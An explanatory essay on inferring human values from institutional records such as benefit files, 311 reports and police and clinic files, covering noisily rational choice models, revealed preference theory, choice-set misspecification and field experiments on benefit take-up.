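# Learning human values from institutional records

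## What does it mean to learn values from institutional records?

Value learning means having an AI system infer what people want or value from evidence, instead of giving it a fixed objective. The evidence can be almost anything people do, such as which of two chatbot answers they prefer, how they drive or what they buy. Institutions also hold a lot of this evidence, because benefit offices, employers, police forces and courts write down what people ask of them and their own decisions. Each entry, such as an award, a refusal, an arrest, a complaint or a ruling, is an institutional record. Learning values from these records means inferring the wants and priorities of the people who contributed to them.

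In a hypothetical case, a woman applies for a disability benefit, and a caseworker adds one line to her file, "Claim refused, insufficient medical evidence." She evidently wanted something, but the record doesn't show whether it was the money or official acknowledgement that she is ill. The caseworker may have judged that she can work, or may have thought she couldn't but refused the claim because a regulation requires a specialist's letter and she sent one from her family doctor. The office may have nearly used up its yearly budget. A manager may have set a daily target for closed cases, and refusing a claim for missing evidence closes it quickly. The line in the file is consistent with all of these explanations, which point to different values held by different people.

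### From a choice to a reward

To infer anything from the refusal, a learner needs a behavioural model, an assumed rule linking what someone wants to what they do. The standard one in AI research treats people as noisily rational: they tend to pick what is best by their own lights, and they slip more often when the options are close. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that many kinds of evidence about human wants, from demonstrations to switching a robot off, fit one formula of this type. In its simpler form it reads:

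P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), summing over every c′ in C

Here c is the option the person chose, and C is the set of options they could choose from. The reward r(c) measures how much the person wants the outcome of c. The coefficient β (beta) measures how reliably they choose options with higher rewards. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come to choose the option with the highest reward almost every time. The sum in the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

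Suppose the caseworker could award or refuse, and set β to 1. On one hypothesis, the caseworker leans towards generosity, with a reward of 1 for awarding and 0 for refusing. The probability of a refusal is then exp(0) / (exp(0) + exp(1)), or 1/3.72, about 0.27. On the other hypothesis, the caseworker leans towards strictness, so the rewards are swapped and the probability of a refusal is 2.72/3.72, about 0.73. A learner that started with even odds on the two hypotheses should put 73% on strictness after seeing the refusal, or 95% if β were 3.

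If the regulation left the caseworker no choice, the option set has only one member. The formula then gives a refusal probability of 1 on both hypotheses, and the learner should stay at even odds. If the learner wrongly assumes there were two options, it will put the probability that the caseworker is strict at 73%, and a thousand such refusals will make it practically certain that the office is full of strict caseworkers. Jeon and colleagues warn more generally that when nobody observes the option set directly, the learner may get it wrong and infer rewards less accurately. This risk applies to benefit files because they rarely list what the caseworker was free to do.

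Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same reasoning to whole courses of action. It infers an agent's objective from its actions, usually by treating a demonstration as a choice among all the paths the agent could have followed. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) restates a long-known difficulty with this method, which is that many reward functions explain the same behaviour. The formula above is a small example. β and r enter it only as a product, so a careful caseworker with weak preferences and a careless one with strong preferences can produce identical files.

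### Whose act is on file

Both r and C belong to whoever acted, so the first thing to settle about a record is who that was.

| Who acted | Typical records | What they chose between |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People dealing with an institution | Claims, complaints | Asking, or letting the matter go |
| Officials | Awards, arrests, hires | Whatever rules, money and supervisors left open |
| Lawmakers and judges | Statutes, rulings | Texts that could win a majority; outcomes the law could support |

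The refused claim records the choices of three parties. The woman applied, the caseworker refused, and people who never met either of them required a specialist's letter. A learner that treats the whole record as evidence of "what people want" merges these parties, even though each chose from a different set of options. The clerks, forms and software that stand between an event and its database entry also affect what gets recorded.

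### Preferences, values and welfare

A preference is a ranking of options, such as the woman's preference for dropping the matter over appealing. A value is a standard by which she judges options, both her own and other people's, such as the belief that the state should treat sick people fairly. Her welfare is how well her life goes, and she might be much better off with the money whether or not she can face the appeal. A record showing that she didn't appeal is most directly evidence about her preference, but even that evidence is open to question because she may not have known that she could appeal.

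Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give an example of how a choice can mislead an observer about the values behind it. A driver cares twice as much about saving time as about saving fuel. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency (time) and −2.0 for sustainability (fuel), and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. Doubling the efficiency score and adding the sustainability score gives −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the highway, so the driver takes the highway, which is slower but burns less fuel. Someone who watched only that trip would conclude that the driver cares more about fuel than time.

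Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, mostly doesn't distinguish values from preferences. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% didn't define or describe "values", and 82% used preferences in place of values. The first figure is rough, because the annotators agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined the term. They agreed about 86% of the time on whether a paper worked with preferences or principles.

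### Why records appeal

Developers commonly train chatbots on ratings from people who compare two answers to a prompt and mark the better one. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) lists unrepresentative sampling among the standing criticisms of this method. The samples also tend to be small. Smart and colleagues found that only 29 of the 94 papers they reviewed stated the number of raters, which was usually below 100, though one paper had 13,000. *ALPHA* (Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that raters are predominantly young, liberal, well educated and non-religious.

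Institutional records seem to avoid the problems of learning values from raters. A sizeable benefits agency decides more than 100 claims a day. The stakes are also real, since a rater loses nothing by choosing the wrong answer, whereas a claimant has spent an afternoon filling in a form and may lose the money for rent. Court archives can go back centuries, which lets a learner see how priorities change. The records also include people who have never rated an AI's answer and never will, although they leave some people out and are not a random sample.

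*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (2025) argues that training a system on observed human preferences before its release can build people's biases into it. This objection is stronger for institutional records, because they also carry the institution's biases.

### The state of the world as evidence

A record is a trace of past action. In AI research, the idea of learning from such traces, without watching anyone act, goes back to Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. They pointed out that when a robot starts work in a place where people have been living, that place "is already optimized for what humans want". In their main example, a robot is told to go to a purple door, and nobody mentions the vase in the middle of the room. But a person, Alice, has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is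 still intact, which would be unlikely if she didn't care about it.

The method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, turns this into a calculation. It describes the world by features, such as the number of broken vases, and describes Alice's reward by a list of weights θ, one for each feature. Given a guess at θ, the noisily rational model yields the probability of any particular history of Alice's actions. Adding up all the histories that end in the state the robot actually sees, s₀, gives the probability of that state:

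p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ), summing over every history that ends in s₀

The algorithm then adjusts θ, step by step, to make s₀ more probable. Each imagined history influences the weights in proportion to how likely it is, given what the robot sees. Finally, the robot adds the inferred reward to the reward it was told to pursue, with a tuning factor to balance the two.

Shah and colleagues tried this in five toy worlds on small grids. The robot walked around the vase. In a room with a toy train running on a track, it left the train alone, while a robot using a rival method that penalised any change from the starting state immediately stepped on the train to stop it from moving. In an orchard with two apples in a basket and no instructions, the robot inferred that Alice wanted apples and kept picking them. In the fourth world, one of two batteries was gone and the train was still running.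 The algorithm inferred both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries, because the two preferences are nearly indistinguishable from the final state alone. The robot still correctly delivered the other battery when the train needed it.

The algorithm failed in the fifth environment, where the vase stood far from any path Alice would have taken from her known starting point. Its survival was therefore no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot broke it. When the robot did not know where Alice had started and had to consider every possibility, it avoided the vase. A similar problem arises in the orchard. If the algorithm assumes that Alice had 100 time steps to pick apples, two apples in the basket suggest that she hardly wanted any. Anyone counting complaints faces the same problem. Two complaints in ten years are stronger evidence that people are satisfied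 if they can complain by phone than if they must turn up in person on a weekday morning.

The assumption that matters most for records is that one person, Alice, arranged these worlds to suit herself. The robot also knew exactly how the world worked, and the researchers wrote the list of features by hand. They describe these last two assumptions as unrealistic. They also note that people want oxygen in the air although no human put it there, so the method would never pick up that preference. They mention environments made by several people with different goals as future work, and an institution's files are an extreme case of this. If a learner treats the refused claim the way the robot treats the vase, it will infer that somebody wanted the woman to go without. Perhaps somebody did, but the woman herself did not.

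### Value systems, simulated agents and advertisements

A 2026 paper by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues deals more directly with differences between people. It splits value learning into two tasks. The first is to learn a grounding, meaning what a word like "comfort" amounts to in a given setting; the second is to learn an agent's value system, meaning how much weight it gives to each value. The method learns the grounding from comparisons between courses of action and the weights through inverse reinforcement learning. It was tested on simulated firefighters, who trade good professional practice against saving lives at all costs, and on simulated drivers on a road network taken from Shanghai. The learned groundings correctly ranked about 99% of random pairs of action sequences for the firefighters and all of them for the drivers.

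Those results are strong, but the setting was favourable. The researchers programmed the agents to choose by their values, and in the second task they gave the learner the agents' decision rules directly, whereas a real application would have only samples of behaviour. The model of the world represents norms and punishments as the chance that breaking a rule leads to a worse state. This is sensible, but it requires the learner to already have a correct account of enforcement, and for most institutional records that account is missing.

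*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, looks for groups that share a value system. It uses pairwise comparisons made by simulated agents. The value systems learned for the groups matched about 97% of the held-out comparisons for the 15 firefighters and about 91% for the 28 drivers. The paper justifies using comparisons on the grounds that learning from traces of behaviour alone is risky, since the learned reward may separate the best behaviour from the rest but fail to rank the rest. Institutional records are mostly traces. A file of awards and refusals, for example, doesn't record which of two refused claimants the caseworker thought more deserving.

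*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) is the only paper in the same line of work to use data from real people. The data came from a survey in which 388 Swiss train travellers each made nine choices between two routes. A single value system for everybody reproduced 80.7% of the choices, and it put practically all its weight on comfort and none on time or cost. One possible reason given in the paper is that, in 28% of cases, the definition of comfort didn't settle which route was more comfortable. The model could then count whichever route the traveller had picked as the comfortable one, so what it labelled "comfort" moved closer to meaning "what people chose".

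Bhattacharyya and colleagues come closest to using institutional records. They took about 1.5 million advertisements from Meta's public archive, which shows how each ad's views were divided among US states, age groups and sexes, and turned them into 50 million training examples for language models. Regions with similar ad audiences also gave similar answers in opinion surveys. The correlation was 0.87 for regions and 0.65 for groups defined by age and sex. Training also helped the models match public opinion. On OpinionQA, a benchmark built from US surveys, a mid-sized model's score rose from 84.3 to 89.4 out of 100, though the largest model gained only about one point.

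The paper calls these data behaviour and reads them as signs of what each group is interested in. But it also says that an ad's audience depends on population size, the audience's interests and the advertiser's targeting, and its census-based correction removes only the effect of population size. Suppose a truck maker aims its ads at Texan men because its marketing department believes they like trucks. If the department is right, the viewing figures will match what Texan men tell pollsters, even if the men did nothing except open an app. This hardly matters for predicting survey answers, but a system meant to act on what viewers want would first have to separate their choices from the advertiser's.

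## When do people's own recorded choices show what they want?

Economists' standard way of inferring wants from choices is revealed preference theory, which takes a choice to show what the chooser prefers among the options available. The theory began with a 1938 paper by the American economist Paul Samuelson. Economists at the time explained demand by preferences and utility, which nobody could observe, and Samuelson wanted to work only from what people buy and at what prices.

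The theory rests on a consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference. If someone picks x when they could have had y, they never pick y when they could have had x. For a shopper, "could have had" means "could afford". Suppose a woman spends $10 a week on bread and eggs. In the first week a loaf costs $1 and a box of eggs $2, and she buys 2 loaves and 4 boxes. In the second week the prices are swapped, and she buys 4 loaves and 2 boxes. In each week the other basket would have cost her only $8. She chose each basket when she could have afforded the other, which breaks the axiom, and no fixed ranking that puts more food above less can explain both purchases. If she had bought 6 loaves and 2 boxes in the first week and 2 loaves and 6 boxes in the second, each basket would have cost $14 in the other week, and her choices would be consistent.

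*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) describes how this idea developed. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker showed that, for the study of demand, a stronger version of the condition is equivalent to assuming that people maximise a utility function. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct such a function from a finite list of purchases. Economists now fit utility functions to observed choices and use them to predict unobserved ones. A value learner would do the same with an institution's files.

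The files are less useful than shopping receipts, though. The axiom can only catch an inconsistency if the same person chooses at least twice, and many claimants appear in a benefit office's records only once. A single choice passes the test automatically, so passing isn't evidence that the person chooses consistently. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) adds that revealed preferences are reliable only for choices people actually face. Applications for existing benefits therefore can't reliably show whether people want one that doesn't exist.

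### What the person thought the options were

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, has long argued that nobody can infer a preference from a choice without knowing what the chooser believed. In an example that Beck repeats, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that she likes wasabi by the spoonful will predict her later choices badly. Similarly, the refused claimant in the previous section may not have known that she could appeal. Researchers who study the preferences of language models face the same problem. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) addresses it by eliciting a model's beliefs separately, to distinguish factual errors from misaligned preferences.

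The philosopher Johanna Thoma (*In defence of revealed preference theory*, 2020) agrees that economists must take beliefs into account when they describe a person's options. She argues that this "limited mentalism" is all they need, and that they can then go on treating preferences as patterns in choice. As Beck reports the proposal, a description of the options must be consistent with what the person believes about them, and it must include any feature whose perceived presence or absence would change the choice. Sam chose to eat what she believed was avocado cream, and under that description her choice does show a preference.

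Beck objects to the second condition. A feature would most obviously change someone's choice because the person cares about it, so economists who follow the rule need to know what people care about before they can describe the options. This is a good objection to the theory as an account of what preferences are, but for someone working from records, Thoma's concession matters more than the rest of the dispute. A file lists the options in the office's terms, "appealed" or "did not appeal", and usually has no field for what the claimant believed. The defence saves the economist's method only if the economist has evidence about beliefs from another source.

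Philosophers also disagree about whether a preference is anything more than a pattern in choices. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers the objection that such a pattern can't explain the choices, while Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, hold that preferences are as real as electrons. Beck uses an example of Thoma's to show how the difference matters in practice. Someone usually drinks coffee but has tea before important meetings, to keep calm. An observer who sees only ordinary days can record that this person prefers coffee to tea, which fits every observation but fails on the first day with an important meeting. Institutional records cover only the rules that were in force, so a learner that advises on new rules is in the same position as this observer and needs some idea of why people chose as they did.

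### Duty and other reasons

In his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", the economist Amartya Sen pointed out that people sometimes choose what they believe is worse for them because they think it is right, which he called commitment. One of his later examples shows how commitment can lead people to violate the weak axiom. A dinner guest politely takes nothing when one apple is left in the basket, but takes one when there are two. Her behaviour isn't confused, even though she chooses nothing over an apple in the first case and the same apple over nothing in the second.

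A dinner guest who takes an apple when there are two but declines the last one seems to choose inconsistently. The inconsistency disappears if we treat "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two" as different acts. That is enough to predict what she will do at the next dinner, but not to tell whether she is still hungry. Similarly, an elderly man may leave a benefit unclaimed because he thinks others need it more. A learner can rightly predict that he won't apply and still be wrong to conclude that the money wouldn't help him.

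Sen's objection is therefore strongest where a system infers people's welfare from their choices. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* similarly calls the satisfaction of revealed preferences at best a "very weak proxy" for something like happiness or autonomy.

Commitment is one of many reasons for a choice that can't be seen in the choice alone. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that a preference is a "thin" concept because it puts one option above another and leaves out why. People build their preferences from reasons and richer ideas such as helpfulness, honesty or health. The researchers propose modeling a decision in three stages: a person evaluates the options by several separate standards, weighs those standards against one another as far as possible, and then decides. A learner that has only the decision can't tell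 which standards the person would apply to a new option, so it has little basis for predicting what they would choose.

The weighing stage can also fail. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a person who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may think neither option is better, yet not consider them equally good. A utility function can't represent this because it gives each option a number. Most forms can't record it either. If she applies for a visa, her file will record her as an applicant, just as it would someone who had no doubts.

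Some records include people's reasons. Someone writing a letter of complaint may explain that they don't mind the delay but resent having been lied to about it. Such an explanation is better evidence of what they value than ticked boxes, although people also write what they think will win the case. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models may have learned the approximate meaning of many of the concepts people use in giving such reasons, and propose building that knowledge into more structured models of how people decide.

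### Wants that shrink to fit

People sometimes stop wanting what they cannot have, without deciding to. Philosophers call the resulting preferences adaptive. *Sour Grapes*, a 1983 book on the subject by the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster, is named after the fable in which a fox can't reach some grapes and concludes that they are sour.

Sen's best-known evidence comes from a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows. Sen thought the widows reported less illness because they had learned not to regard their own condition as something to complain about, not because they were so much healthier. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes malnourished women in a village in Andhra Pradesh without a reliable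 supply of clean water. They seem to have felt no anger about their conditions until they learned from a government programme that they could expect better.

If this is common, complaint records can mislead, because the people an institution serves worst may complain least. But people also adjust their wants sensibly. A man of forty who no longer hopes to play professional football isn't deceiving himself, and Elster distinguished deliberate changes to one's own desires from those that happen unnoticed. A learner also can't assume that contented poor people really want something else, since that would let it attribute any want to anybody. Evidence of the kind Nussbaum gives is more useful, because it shows what people asked for once they had reason to think they might get it. A file compiled under one set of conditions doesn't include such evidence.

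### The same behaviour, opposite wants

The difficulties so far come from missing information about beliefs, reasons or circumstances. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that a problem remains even with full information about what a person would do in every situation. They describe a person by a pair (p, R). The reward function R represents what the person wants, and the planner p is everything that turns those wants into actions, including biases and mistakes. The learner is given only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and has to infer R from it.

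Without further assumptions, people's recorded choices can't show what they want. For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner (a rule for turning rewards into behavior) that produces π from R, because a planner can simply produce π whatever R is. In statistical terms, the reward isn't identifiable, meaning that the data don't narrow it down to one value.

Take a woman who never claims a benefit. These explanations all fit her behaviour perfectly:

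- She wants nothing, and would act as she does whatever she wanted.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and does it flawlessly.
- She wants the opposite of what she does, and gets every decision wrong.
- She wants the money, and the application form defeats her.

Most people would think the last explanation more sensible than the others, but a learner that prefers simple explanations probably wouldn't choose it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. By this measure, the first three explanations are among the simplest, because a program can construct them directly from the behaviour. The sensible explanation is probably longer, since it has to specify which forms she struggles with, and how badly. Any pair (p, R) also has an about equally simple mirror image (−p, −R), in which both the person's wants and her planning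 are reversed. A learner that picks the wrong pair can do great harm. Without assumptions about the planner, it can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible mistake would cause.

The paper proves the result about arbitrary planners, but it gives only informal arguments for its conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex. People judge one another's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which observation alone can't supply. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose one such assumption, that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. If so, a hasty decision is weaker evidence of what someone wants than one she considered for a long time. The assumption also makes the fourth explanation far more plausible than the third,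 because a long form uses up attention, but limited attention wouldn't make a person systematically defeat her own aims.

### A wrong list of options

The previous section showed how a learner misjudges a caseworker if it overlooks a regulation that left the caseworker no choice. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies such mistakes systematically. A model is misspecified when its assumptions differ from how the data were produced. The paper opens with the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping is all she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, bigger packet will infer that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

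The researchers simulated people and robots on small grids with lava and a goal. The simulated person picked the best available route. The robot inferred the person's reward from that route, using either the correct list of available routes or a wrong one, and then used the inferred reward to plan its own route. They ran 24 trials for each kind of mistake. The loss was the true reward the robot earned after learning from the correct list minus what it earned after learning from the wrong one. The goal was worth 2 points.

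The median loss was zero for every kind of mistake, but the averages differed widely. When the best route was open to the person and on the robot's list of the person's options, the average loss was close to zero, even if the rest of the list was wrong. When the best route was on the list but closed to the person, the average loss was 0.23 if the list included all the person's real options. If the list also left out some of those options, the average rose to 2.06, and the worst case was 24.7. In those bad cases, the route the person took could be the worst one on the robot's list. The robot then inferred that the person was seeking out long walks and lava, when the person was trying to avoid them.

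Benefit records easily produce this pattern. Suppose a woman values a benefit at 3, but the effort and worry of applying count for −4, so she doesn't apply. Her options were worth 0 for not applying and −1 for applying. A learner that ignores the effort and worry would assign them values of 0 and 3, replacing the difficult claim she could have made with an effortless one that wasn't available to her. Suppose the learner starts with even odds on two hypotheses, that she values the benefit at 3 or that she would dislike receiving it, at −3. Under the noisily rational formula with β = 1, it would become 95% confident that she doesn't want the benefit after observing that she didn't apply. A learner that included the effort and worry would be only 58% confident.

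Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a generous list of options, since this makes the worst kind of mistake rarer, but that wouldn't help here. If the learner added the hard claim and kept the easy one, it would still be 95% confident in the wrong answer. It has to remove the easy claim from the list, which requires knowing how hard it is to claim.

### People who don't claim

Public administration scholars use the term "administrative burden" for the learning, paperwork and stress involved in dealing with an institution. The institution determines most of this burden, but the statistics show only that a person didn't apply. In the United States in 2012, take-up of food assistance from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), meaning the share of entitled people who received it, was 83% overall but only 42% among the elderly. The benefit was worth about $1,500 a year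 to an elderly household, or about 15% of its income.

Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-Up and Targeting*, tested why so many people who qualify for SNAP don't enroll. They studied about 30,000 people in Pennsylvania aged 60 or over who were not on SNAP but were on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, so nearly all were likely to qualify. The researchers divided them at random into three equal groups. The first group received a letter and a reminder postcard saying that they probably qualified, with a number to call. The second received almost the same letter, but the number reached staff who filled in the application with the caller and helped to collect the documents. The third received nothing.

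Nine months later, 6% of the people who had received nothing were enrolled, compared with 11% of those who got the letter and 18% of those who got both the letter and help by phone. A learner that saw only the untreated group's records would find that 94% had not taken a benefit worth $1,500 a year, and might infer that old people in Pennsylvania don't much want help with food. But people were assigned to the groups at random, so the groups should have wanted that help about equally. About 12% of the untreated group would have enrolled if they had received the letter and phone help, which cost about $60 for each additional person enrolled.

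In the study's model, a person expects the benefit to be worth (1 + ε)B, where B is its true value and ε is the error in the person's estimate. Applying also takes time and effort, and perhaps causes shame. In simplified form, people apply if the gain they expect outweighs this burden. Those who don't apply may have little use for the money, face a high burden or underestimate the benefit, and the lack of an application doesn't show which. The evidence was consistent with underestimation, and suggested that it was greater among needier people.

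Economists have long suggested that application hurdles can be useful filters, because people who badly need the money will put up with the forms and others won't bother. On this view, people who don't apply may not need the help. Behavioural economists reply that poverty wears down the attention that forms require. The Pennsylvania results partly support both views. People who enrolled because of the letters and help were less needy than those who enrolled unprompted, which is consistent with the filter argument. They qualified for smaller benefits and had been in hospital less often. But about 70% of those who received letters never called, and they looked needier than the people who did. A learner that treated the assisted group's enrolment as the true level of demand would still miss many of the people with the most to gain.

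Applying took real work in Pennsylvania, but Bhargava and Manoli (2015), in *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, studied a case where it took almost none. The earned income tax credit is a US payment to people on low wages, and about a quarter of those entitled to it don't claim it. With the Internal Revenue Service, the researchers wrote to all 35,050 Californian tax filers who appeared to qualify for 2009 and had ignored a first notice. The recipients were owed $511 on average and earned around $14,000. To claim the money, they had to sign a one-page worksheet and post it in a stamped envelope.

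The researchers varied the letters at random. Of the people sent a plain control version, 14% claimed. A cleaner layout or a shorter worksheet raised this to 23%, and adding the range of possible payments to the headline of the simplified notice raised it to 31%. Messages meant to reduce stigma, or to reassure people about the time needed and the penalties for mistakes, made no difference. In accompanying surveys, people tended to underestimate both their chances of qualifying and the size of the credit, and they saw little shame in claiming.

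These people had all passed up the money twice, when they filed their taxes and when the first notice came, and a learner would have taken that as firm evidence of indifference. Yet 22% of them claimed within months, when another envelope arrived. If the options are "claim" and "don't claim", those who claimed broke the weak axiom. Thoma's rule would remove the inconsistency by describing the options as each person understood them, but the tax file doesn't contain that information. The percentages shouldn't be applied to other groups, because people in this sample had already missed two chances to claim and were owed less than typical claimants.

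The two experiments also show that benefit records can't all be corrected with the same assumption about whether people who don't claim are needier than those who do. Among Californians with dependents, simpler letters helped the lowest earners most, but in Pennsylvania, letters and assistance mostly reached the better off among the poor.

### Streets that nobody reports

Many North American cities run a hotline, often on the number 311, for reporting problems such as potholes and fallen trees. New York's receives more than 3 million reports a year. If a neighbourhood sends in few reports, it may have few problems, or its residents may not report them. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, prove that one can't tell which explanation is right from a list of reported incidents that omits repeat reports of the same incident,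 so they use the repeats.

The researchers can estimate how long fallen branches go unreported without knowing how many fell. Once a first report establishes that a branch is there, they count how many more people report it before an inspector arrives or a fixed cut-off passes. Suppose ten branches in one district draw 20 further reports over a combined 40 days, or half a report per day for each branch. If reports arrive independently and at a steady average rate, the average wait before the first report is 1 divided by that rate, or about two days. If ten branches elsewhere draw only 10 further reports over a combined 40 days, the average wait there is four days.

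The researchers applied a fuller version of this method to New Yorkers' requests about street trees between mid-2017 and mid-2020. Dangerous trees in poor condition went unreported for an estimated 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For roots that damage pavements or sewers, the estimates were 111 and 221 days. Residents reported problems faster in neighbourhoods that were denser, richer, whiter or had more graduates. More than 900,000 reports from Chicago also showed large differences between neighbourhoods, although some of the links with residents' characteristics differed from those in New York.

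A learner that treated calls as a measure of concern would conclude that people in Queens care roughly half as much about dangerous trees as people in Manhattan do. If the city acted on that conclusion, it would widen an existing gap in how quickly it deals with them. The city dealt with the most dangerous cases within 2 days of the estimated start of the problem in Manhattan, and within 14 days in Queens. Incident counts wouldn't have revealed which neighbourhoods were slow to report either, because those with more recorded incidents per tree reported, if anything, slightly more slowly.

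The parks department is considering several remedies, such as ranking jobs by when the problem probably began and sending inspectors to places that rarely call. These remedies address the problems with trees, but the reporting rate still doesn't measure how much people care, because it also depends on how many of them walk past, whether they know the number and whether they expect anyone to come. The method also doesn't work for private problems such as bed bugs in a flat, because independent witnesses don't come by to report the same thing. An unclaimed benefit is even more private, since only the person who hasn't applied could report it.

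## How does an event become a record, and what does each step add?

A benefits office has no record of a benefit that nobody claims, and several people have already handled a claim by the time it enters the files. A record's data-generating process is the full chain of events, rules and decisions that produces it. The chain usually starts with a need or an event. The person then comes into contact with the institution, an official decides what to do, and someone codes the result into categories. Later, someone may correct or delete the entry.

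People other than those who are unhappy can change the number of recorded complaints at each step, so 300 complaints may not mean 300 unhappy people. A learner that reads them that way relies on an assumption that Raffel describes in *Records as Phenomena*, a study of medical records. People usually assume that the event produces the record, and that neither the record nor its writer produces the event.

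### From the event to the official

Policy shapes the record before anyone contacts the institution, because a law or rule defines what counts as an event. A man who sleeps in his car may be homeless under one council's definition and not under another's. In *A Note on the Uses of Official Statistics* (1963), the sociologists Kitsuse and Cicourel argued that researchers must explain rates of crime and other deviance by the actions of the organisations that compile them. As Selke and Pepinsky (1982) describe this view, legislatures define the behaviour, the police classify and record it, and the crime rate measures these organisational processes, not the actual amount of crime. This view is too strong if it means that crime has no effect on the rate, but it is a good warning against reading the rate as a simple count of crimes.

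The next step is contact with the institution. People who want a benefit have to reach the office, and the previous section described how forms and poor information stop many of them. Police often initiate contact themselves, so it depends on enforcement choices. If a police force doubles its patrols on one street, it will probably find more drug offences there even if nobody's behaviour changes.

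Trace (2002), in *What is Recorded is Never Simply 'What Happened'*, reviews research on how law enforcement agencies keep records, including Merry Morash's study of which young people acquire a police record. Many young offenders escape police notice. Boys who had delinquent friends, or who broke the law with their friends, were the most likely to have an arrest record, and girls in all-female groups were the least likely. Morash attributes this to officers learning on the job which cues to treat as signs of delinquency. Young people who show those cues may be no worse behaved than others but are more likely to be arrested. A record can also change how other people treat a boy. If officers then watch him more closely, his first record helps to produce a second, which contradicts the assumption Raffel describes.

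Once there is contact, an official has to decide what to do. The best-known account of such officials is the political scientist Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). Teachers, police officers and welfare workers have too little time for their cases, and their rules are too general to settle every one. They develop routines to cope, and Lipsky argued that these routines effectively become the policy the public gets. A caseworker with 80 files may refuse a claim because a doctor's letter is missing, while a colleague with 20 would have phoned the doctor.

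Officials also respond to what local people want. Trace describes a study by Albert Meehan of an American suburb where residents pressed the police to keep their children out of court. The police made fewer formal arrests and relied more on surveillance, which they noted on small cards for internal use. Meehan observed that towns with apparently equal levels of juvenile misbehaviour can have very different official rates of juvenile crime. A learner could wrongly conclude from the suburb's low rate that its teenagers were well behaved, when the rate was better evidence of how parents wanted the police to treat their children.

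*Producing Official Crimes* (Maxfield, Lewis and Szoc, 1980) found that the racial and income characteristics of Chicago neighbourhoods did not explain differences in how the police recorded crimes. A learner that corrected Chicago's figures on the assumption that officers recorded less in poor areas could have added an error.

### What goes into the file

The sociologist Harold Garfinkel discovered the problem of incomplete files by accident. He and his colleagues expected to learn from the files of a psychiatric outpatient clinic at the University of California, Los Angeles, how it selected people for treatment. They hired sociology graduates to read the files and let them make inferences, but much of the information was still missing. *„Gute“ organisatorische Gründe für „schlechte“ Krankenakten* (Garfinkel, 2000), the German translation of a chapter from 1967, reports what they found in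 661 cases. The table gives a few examples; in the remaining cases, the readers had to infer the answer.

| Item | Stated in the file | No information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinician at the intake interview | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| Age | 91.2% | 5.5% |
| Occupation | 39.0% | 55.6% |
| Education | 35.3% | 60.7% |
| Motivation for therapy | 28.4% | 32.0% |

Garfinkel thought carelessness was the least interesting explanation for the gaps in clinic files. The same gaps appeared in one clinic after another and persisted when people tried to fill them. One reason was that some facts took much longer to collect than others. A receptionist can note a patient's sex and approximate age at a glance, but a full work history takes a long conversation. Staff also had little reason to collect facts for an unknown future purpose, especially when doing so took time from patients. They couldn't predict when a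 superior might use a file to check on them, so they were careful about what they put in it.

His main argument was that staff keep files in case they have to show that clinician and patient dealt with each other properly. A file can serve this purpose well and still be poor data for research. Its gaps are therefore not random, and a learner shouldn't fill them in as if they were. The entries are also partly evidence of what staff thought a future reader would want to see.

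In one police example from Trace's review, a patrol officer called Barnes handed in his reports on a violent arrest. His sergeant told him to write that he was kicked in the face before he entered the patrol wagon, because otherwise he would face a brutality complaint. Barnes rewrote the report twice before the sergeant was satisfied. In another, Malcolm Coulthard found that some police interviews written up from memory looked more like word-for-word transcripts than those officers had taken down at the time. A learner that judged reliability by the amount of detail would trust the ones written from memory more.

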